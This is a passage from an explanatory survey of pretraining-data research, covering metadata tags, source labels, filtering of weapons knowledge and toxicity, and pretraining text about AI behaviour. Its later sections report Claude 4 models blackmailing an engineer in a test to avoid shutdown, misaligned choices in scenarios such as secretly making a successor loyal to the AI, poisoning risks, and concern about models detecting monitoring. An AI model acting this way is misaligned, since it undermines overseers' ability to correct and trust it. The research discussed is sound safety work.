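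When a partly trained model was trained further, tags reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of up to 2.8, including the computation used by the judge. The model did better than one trained normally only when the prompt contained a quality label, and about as well without one. The tags therefore seem to have helped it distinguish good text from bad more than they improved its default output.

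The evidence from the longest training run is mixed. Cui and colleagues took a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 18 trillion tokens and trained it on up to 34 billion more, of either mathematics or code. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after this additional training.

| Test | Before | After ordinary training | After training with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 92.1% | 78.3% | 87.5% |
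| MATH (mathematics) | 77.6% | 66.1% | 69.6% |
| HumanEval (code) | 59.0% | 59.7% | 70.0% |
| MBPP (code) | 59.6% | 60.0% | 55.3% |

Training with tags beat ordinary training on three of the four tests, but the extra mathematics data lowered the model's scores on both mathematics tests, with or without tags. The experiment also doesn't show how tags would affect a full run of 18 trillion tokens, since they appeared only in the final part of training.

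The researchers also replaced the labels with critiques of one or two sentences, which raised the average in one experiment from 53.1% to 55.7%. But putting a critique in the prompt also raised the ordinary model's average, from 46.8% to 49.6%. When compared with an ordinary model given the same kind of prompt, the model trained on critiques scored 6.1 points higher and the model trained on labels scored 6.3 points higher. Training on critiques therefore had no clear advantage over training on labels.

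A set of two or even five tags can steer a model in only one direction. Castillo and colleagues instead describe each passage with features from a list of 844, built by breaking down another model's internal activity into interpretable parts. The model receives these features through a separate channel as it generates text, and the text cannot alter them. Their 3-billion-parameter model, trained on FineWeb-Edu, resisted hostile prompts much better than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had trained on over 20 times as many tokens. The attackers controlled only the text, so the result depends on the developer keeping users out of the feature channel.

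### Web addresses as labels

Quality tags require scoring the text, but nearly every web page already has an address that can serve as a source label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. Their method, MeCo, does this for the first 90% of training and uses plain text for the last 10%, so that the model also works without addresses. They compute the loss only on the document, because training the model to predict the addresses slightly hurt its results.

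A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens of DCLM's data averaged 56.7% on ten tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo achieved the same score with a third less data. MeCo also improved models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and worked with two other web datasets. The researchers trained each model only once, so a one-point gain could be partly due to chance, but the consistency of the gains is encouraging.

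A model that saw addresses throughout training, with no plain text at the end, scored only 50.3% on test questions without addresses. Mixing in 10% plain text evenly throughout the run gave 56.4%, slightly less than saving it for the end.

When the researchers replaced each address with a random string, always the same one for the same site, the average was again 56.7%, so the result doesn't depend on the meaning of the addresses. Short topic descriptions written by a language model gave 56.6%, but producing them took about as much computation as training the model. The labels seem to help because they group similar documents together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful groups, or may organise what it learns better, but they didn't establish which.

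The addresses can also be used to steer the model after training. The model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the output less toxic. Invented addresses also worked, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions.

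### When labels help

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) did not reproduce MeCo's gain. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, and the model trained with their version of MeCo scored no higher than the one trained normally. This may be because they used different data and a different test suite from the MeCo paper. Another model, trained with full page URLs and with unlabelled text mixed in throughout, matched the normally trained model's final score after 60 billion tokens.

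That saving appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the labelled model scored 46.9% and the ordinary one 46.7%. Quality scores and WebOrganizer's topic and format labels gave no speed-up, although the WebOrganizer labels were useful for steering what the model wrote.

The quality labels may have failed because they were too coarse. FineWeb-Edu excludes pages that score below 3, so the rounded scores can take only three values. A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), tried more detailed labels with the same kind of model.

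| Label in front of the text | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full page address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, about ten times finer | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, in a language model's own words | 47.3% |
| Five blank tokens | 47.1% |

The finer quality score saved about as much training text as the address did, but combining the two gave no lasting benefit. The five tokens in the last row produced most of the gain of the finer quality score, even though they were identical for every document and carried no information about it. The model's attention to these tokens came to reflect a document's quality, so the model had partly learned the label on its own. Placing the label after the text and training the model to predict it also helped with some labels.

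An experiment with artificial languages helps explain why prompt length matters. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of symbols generated from 32 possible grammars. Five two-way choices determined each sequence's grammar, and the labels revealed none, some or all of these choices. For models trained with labels, half of the training sequences were still unlabelled. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether the model continued it grammatically.

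| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Three of five choices labelled | All five labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

A model that often receives the label gets less practice at inferring it from a few symbols. With a short prompt it can't identify which grammar to use, but with a longer one it matches or slightly outperforms a model trained without labels. The problem is less severe with real text, because a short question is usually recognisable as a question, and neither the MeCo models nor Fan and colleagues' models failed this badly. Average loss on unlabelled text was the same with and without labels in training, so a developer who measured only loss would have missed both the harm and the benefit.

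At least one large open model uses source labels throughout its training data. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model with 11 billion active parameters, each example begins with its content type (such as code, book or web page), language, domain and source. The labels don't include a quality score. The model first learns to predict these labels along with the text. A later stage drops them from the loss, on the assumption that the model has by then learned to use them. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do something similar.

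### Learning which sources to rely on

People are more likely to remember a claim as fact if they know it comes from an encyclopedia. Two experiments with artificial data tested whether labels have a similar effect on what a model retains.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of this information each model stored per parameter. One eighth of the training tokens described people whose details appeared 100 times each. The rest was junk data, made up of biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. Adding the junk reduced the amount the model learned about the first group by a factor of 20, even though it saw their details as often as before.

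When every useful biography began with the same special token, the loss in stored knowledge shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With the token and 300 repetitions, the model stored as much as it had from 100 repetitions without junk, compared with a third as much when the token was absent. The training data did not explain what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of Wikipedia's text, and suggest that developers add domain names to all their data.

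The junk in this experiment, though, had the same form as the useful text and differed only in that its facts appeared too rarely for the model to learn them. It wasn't false or badly written. When the junk repeated the details of just 1,000 people, it did no harm, with or without a token. The experiment therefore shows that a label can direct a model's limited capacity towards facts that recur, which is different from directing it towards true facts. The experiment also used only two sources, whereas the web has millions, many of which have both good and bad pages.

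Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing reliability. They gave famous people random strings as aliases and further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages. The first stage contained definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag and "xyz" is the alias. It also contained questions with answers, such as what xyz did (queen). Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with another tag never did.

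The second stage introduced new aliases, some defined under the reliable tag and the rest under the other tag, but included no questions about them. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned both sets of definitions equally well as text, with almost identical training losses, but it made more use of the reliably tagged set. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions with different random strings. It became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

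The researchers mainly explain the effect by gradient alignment, which is also the basis for scoring documents by how they affect training. After the first stage, the gradients of new definitions with the reliable tag aligned better with those of the matching questions. The effect faded as the researchers averaged each training step over more examples, which fits their explanation. But the models also got worse overall, so this evidence is inconclusive.

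One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to rely on the good source. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, and it didn't happen when they combined the two stages. Word order also mattered, and the effect disappeared unless the person's name came last.

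In this experiment, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training data. If many pages repeat the same falsehood, a site that also repeats it would look more reliable than one that corrects it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that someone could exploit the effect to poison a model. They used only toy datasets, and they say an important next step is to test the effect on the kind of data that real language models train on.

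## Filtering pretraining text for harmful knowledge and for how AI is portrayed

Conditional training keeps bad text in the training data, but many developers don't want their models to learn things like how to make a biological weapon. They delete documents on such topics, which they find with much the same tools they use to assess quality, including word lists and small classifiers trained on a judge's labels.

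Some mistakes cost more here. If a quality filter keeps a poor page, the model reads a little more spam. If a safety filter keeps the wrong page, the model may learn the very thing the developer wanted to leave out. A developer can turn this into a threshold. Let p be the probability that a document is harmful, m the cost of missing a harmful document and d the cost of deleting a harmless one. Keeping the document has an expected cost of p · m, and deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · d, so deleting is better when

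p > d/(d + m)

If keeping a harmful document is 99 times as bad as deleting a harmless one, the developer should delete every document with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

### Why most of the deleted text is harmless

Dangerous documents are rare, so even an accurate classifier deletes mostly harmless text. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains dangerous knowledge. A classifier catches 98% of these documents and wrongly flags 2% of the others. In a million documents, the result is:

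| | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 1,000 | 980 |
| Harmless documents | 999,000 | 19,980 |

Only 980 of the 20,960 flagged documents are harmful, or 4.7%. In general, if π is the share of documents that are harmful, r the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags, its precision is

r · π/(r · π + f · (1 − π))

For half of the flagged documents to be harmful in this example, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 1,000.

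The developer loses 2% of the corpus, which is easy to replace with other text. But most of the wrongly flagged documents will probably be those most similar to the target, such as pages on vaccines or the immune system, so the developer needs to test the finished model on those neighbouring subjects as well as on general knowledge.

### Toxicity filters

The first widely used safety filters targeted offensive language. The original version of C4, the 2019 web dataset, left out every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities. Such a rule excludes a medical page that uses a listed word just as it excludes a page that uses the word as an insult. Later filters used classifiers such as Perspective, a Google service trained on online comments that people had rated for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups.

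*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) lists 17 well-known models or model families. All of them used some kind of quality filter, but only four used a toxicity filter. To test the effects of both kinds of filter, the researchers trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and the Pile. For toxicity, they deleted documents whose Perspective scores were above a threshold, and tried five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. For quality, they used the classifier from Google's PaLM with four thresholds. They also tried inverse filters, which delete the least toxic or the highest-quality text. They then fine-tuned each model on question-answering datasets, 30 in all, and measured how often it continued a prompt with toxic text.

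Quality filtering left less text to train on but still improved the models' answers to questions. It also made the models generate more toxic text. Toxicity filtering reduced toxic output but made the models worse at answering questions. Deleting the least toxic documents improved performance on some tasks.

One reason is that documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores on average than documents with low ones. Books were the most toxic part of the Pile and also contained high-quality text, so a filter that scores book-like writing highly can easily let through more profanity and sexual content. The benefit of toxicity filtering may be somewhat overstated, because the same classifier, Perspective, both filtered the training text and scored the output. This problem doesn't affect the finding that quality filtering made the output more toxic, because the quality filter used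 a different classifier.

### Filtering out knowledge of weapons

A toxicity filter targets a style of writing. Two studies from August 2025 tested whether developers can remove a body of knowledge instead.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes an attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. It compares six kinds of classifier. The one that used the least compute searched for the names of dangerous things, and the one that used the most had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each document against a written policy. Another used two language models, one of them specialised in weapons text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better than the other did. This comparison is close to the density ratio used in ordinary quality classifiers,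 but it is estimated differently.

The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they used Claude to write some, both harmful and harmless. The Sonnet judge had the best F1 score, 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so they scanned it with the small model and tried using Sonnet as a second check.

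Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered models' scores on weapons questions, but adding Sonnet as a second check removed this benefit. Models trained on the doubly checked data scored slightly higher than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. If so, a filter's F1 score on synthetic text is a poor guide to how well it works.

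With the small classifier alone, accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. At this setting the researchers found no significant drop on prose, code, general knowledge, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. However, even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about removing this knowledge from a frontier model. Anthropic doesn't report how much text it deleted.

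O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, published far more detail. The researchers, mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages:

1. A list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from relevant papers. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to the second stage.
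2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which reads the flagged documents and decides which to delete.

The developer can also skip the second stage and delete everything the word list flags. The full pipeline took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

In a labelled test, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were about the target subject. Its precision is lower on the web, where the subject is much rarer than in the test set, in which it made up 36% of documents. In the main pretraining corpus of 410 million documents, the list flagged 8.4%. When the researchers set the classifier's confidence threshold at 50%, the two stages together deleted 0.9% of the corpus. If that threshold is about right, nearly nine in ten of the documents the word list flagged were harmless.

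For most of their two-stage runs, the researchers chose a far lower threshold of 0.0105. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, the formula would make this the right threshold for a developer who considers keeping a harmful document about 94 times as bad as deleting a harmless one.

The table shows the results for every combination of filters in the main run and in midtraining (the final 50 billion tokens). The third column gives scores on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology. In the fourth, the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, which makes it harder to guess from the wording. Random guessing scores 25% on both. The last column gives the average score on four general tests.

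| Main run | Midtraining | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

When the answer options were hidden, all the filtered models scored close to chance. Average scores on general benchmarks did not fall, though much of the apparent improvement comes from one test of predicting the last word of a passage. Scores on MMLU, which includes some biology, fell by up to 1.8 points.

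O'Brien and colleagues also found a weakness in WMDP, the standard test of this knowledge, which supplied the questions for both studies. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. Three language models all answered the same 32% of those questions correctly when shown only the answer options. The multiple-choice column leaves out that 32%. Anthropic doesn't mention such a correction, so its scores may partly reflect skill at guessing.

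Filtered models also withstood up to 300 million tokens of training meant to restore the removed knowledge, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

The researchers also tried to teach the model false biology, but this didn't work. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous papers with wrong facts and added the rewritten versions to midtraining. This often raised the model's scores on weapons questions, perhaps because the model became familiar with the vocabulary and got better at guessing.

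### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering pretraining text can keep a model from learning certain facts, but the model can still use those facts if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. This limitation matters more as models come with search tools, although a person who can give a model the right paper could also read it themselves.

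This could be an advantage for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The researchers suggest that it could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. A developer that releases its model for download can't control access this way. O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for downloadable models. He argues that it may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable, because a better model needs less help to work out what a filter removed.

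In a post on GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering, Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can remove them cleanly. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model.

### What developers do now

OpenAI has used this kind of filter on at least one model, its open-weights model. The model card, quoted in Fortune (2025), describes filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies could all do this but are too secretive for anyone to know whether they do.

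Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's data but didn't filter it for weapons knowledge. It leaves detection of individual harms to future models. Beam scored 52% on the text questions in a test of practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts, though Reflection notes that answering questions isn't the same as succeeding in a laboratory. Reflection rates Beam's effect on biological risk as limited because the model doesn't add much to what comparable open models can already do. By that standard, a developer has little reason to filter as long as its competitors don't.

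### Rewriting harmful pages

Developers can also choose text for its effect on how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) grade web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They use two classifiers and keep the score that rates the page as more harmful, because they would rather flag a harmless page than miss a harmful one.

The researchers then rewrote many of the harmful pages instead of deleting them, so that the model would still learn the facts. One original page shows a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920, surrounded by website menus. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history. A language model produced 100 billion tokens of such text in twelve styles. The researchers also turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant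 declines a harmful request and explains why, then turned those conversations into articles about ethics. They also tagged harmful passages, as in conditional training, and had the model avoid continuations that seemed to lead towards the tag.

With all these changes, the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers fell from 38.8% to 8.4% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't get worse, though the model refused more harmless requests. The drop reflects both the training data and the method of avoiding the tag, so it doesn't show how much the rewritten text contributed by itself.

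### Text about how AI behaves

The web also contains a lot of text about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers on how AI might deceive its developers. Some researchers worry that a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to act, and then acts that way when a prompt identifies it as an AI. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing goals the developers don't want.

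In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on text from which a word filter had removed about 9% of the documents, and with them most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

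The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the second column but not those in the third.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
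|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. The researchers wrote roughly 2,800 of them for each scenario in the second column, which is close to training on the test, but the third column shows that the effect carried over to scenarios they hadn't written examples for.

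The evidence that bad portrayals do harm is weaker. Choosing at random would give the aligned action 50% of the time, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight preference for it. Adding stories of misaligned AI changed that preference by six percentage points in the scenarios the stories covered and had no effect in the others. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed neutral and positive discussion, so the bad portrayals may not have been the cause. The researchers also trained each model only once.

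The benefit of training on examples of aligned AI persisted after the models were later trained as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline model. The assistant training was less extensive than what frontier developers do, and its safety examples mostly covered toxic or dangerous requests rather than situations like those in the test.

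The timing of the examples mattered little. Adding 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of base training gave a rate of 15.2% after assistant training, while spreading about ten times as many over the whole run gave 13.2%. A developer could therefore train an existing model on such text without repeating its pretraining.

The average over seven ordinary benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the examples appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared late. Tice and colleagues describe this loss as minimal, but four points is more than Wettig and colleagues gained from either of the two quality filters they measured, although the tests were different. Part of the loss may come from chance or from a change in the order of the data.

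### Anthropic's documents about Claude

Anthropic has used similar documents with much larger models, but at a later stage. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on synthetic documents after it had finished pretraining. They then trained it on conversations and, in some experiments, with reinforcement learning. Their results therefore show what text in the style of pretraining data can do, but don't show what happens when a developer changes the pretraining corpus.

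The researchers wanted to fix a fault in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that Claude's safety training had mostly covered chats, so when the model acted on its own, it relied on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. In one sabotage test, the model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

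Some of the new documents discussed Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, and others were stories about AI characters that behaved that way. Although none of the stories targeted blackmail, training on a large set of both kinds of document reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Models also learned the constitution's content better from documents than from conversations containing the same information.

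Anthropic has applied the methods in the paper to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. But those methods include better conversations and more varied reinforcement learning as well as documents, so the improvements can't be attributed to the documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why the documents work, or whether the effect depends on the kind of story.

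### Whether a model needs to see bad examples

Even if good examples help this much, some researchers think deleting the bad ones can backfire, because a model may have to learn what bad behaviour looks like in order to avoid it.

The best evidence for this view comes from models trained to refuse harmful requests. Maini and colleagues found that removing harmful text from a model's pretraining data could make the model easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues retested two of these models and found that the one trained on filtered text was only slightly harder to retrain for harmful purposes than the ordinary one, and much more vulnerable to some prompts. These models have only 1.7 billion parameters, so they may not be a good guide to larger ones.

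*Alignment Pretraining* reports that, surprisingly, the model pretrained on extra stories about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one pretrained on ordinary text, after both were trained as assistants. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Many of their examples of good behaviour also describe a misaligned action, which the AI considers and rejects.

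Training a model on examples of declining to misbehave seems to work better when the examples explain why. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which the assistant passed up a chance to misbehave, and its rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used responses that reasoned about the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

Other results support filtering. The word filter in *Alignment Pretraining* cut misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points before any assistant training. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, filtering was one of the two best methods for reducing toxic text. The results in *Deep Ignorance* clearly favour deleting weapons knowledge from the training data.

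O'Brien and colleagues propose a distinction between knowledge and tendencies that would reconcile most of this. Knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that isn't trained on them won't have it. A tendency, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, needs no special facts, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. Deleting the obvious examples only leaves the model without practice at recognising them.

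This fits the evidence on weapons well but the evidence on behaviour less well, because filters did reduce toxic text and misaligned choices. But the studies measured different things. A filter can improve a model's default behaviour and still leave the model easier to manipulate, so a developer who tests only default behaviour could miss the harm.

Some documents contain both harmful knowledge and bad examples of AI behavior. For example, a research paper on how an AI could deceive its developers both portrays AI as deceptive and explains how to deceive them. Chen and colleagues suggest deleting such papers. Tice and colleagues generally prefer adding good examples, but they also suggest removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since a model could use them to work out when it is being watched. Neither group tested a filter aimed at these documents.
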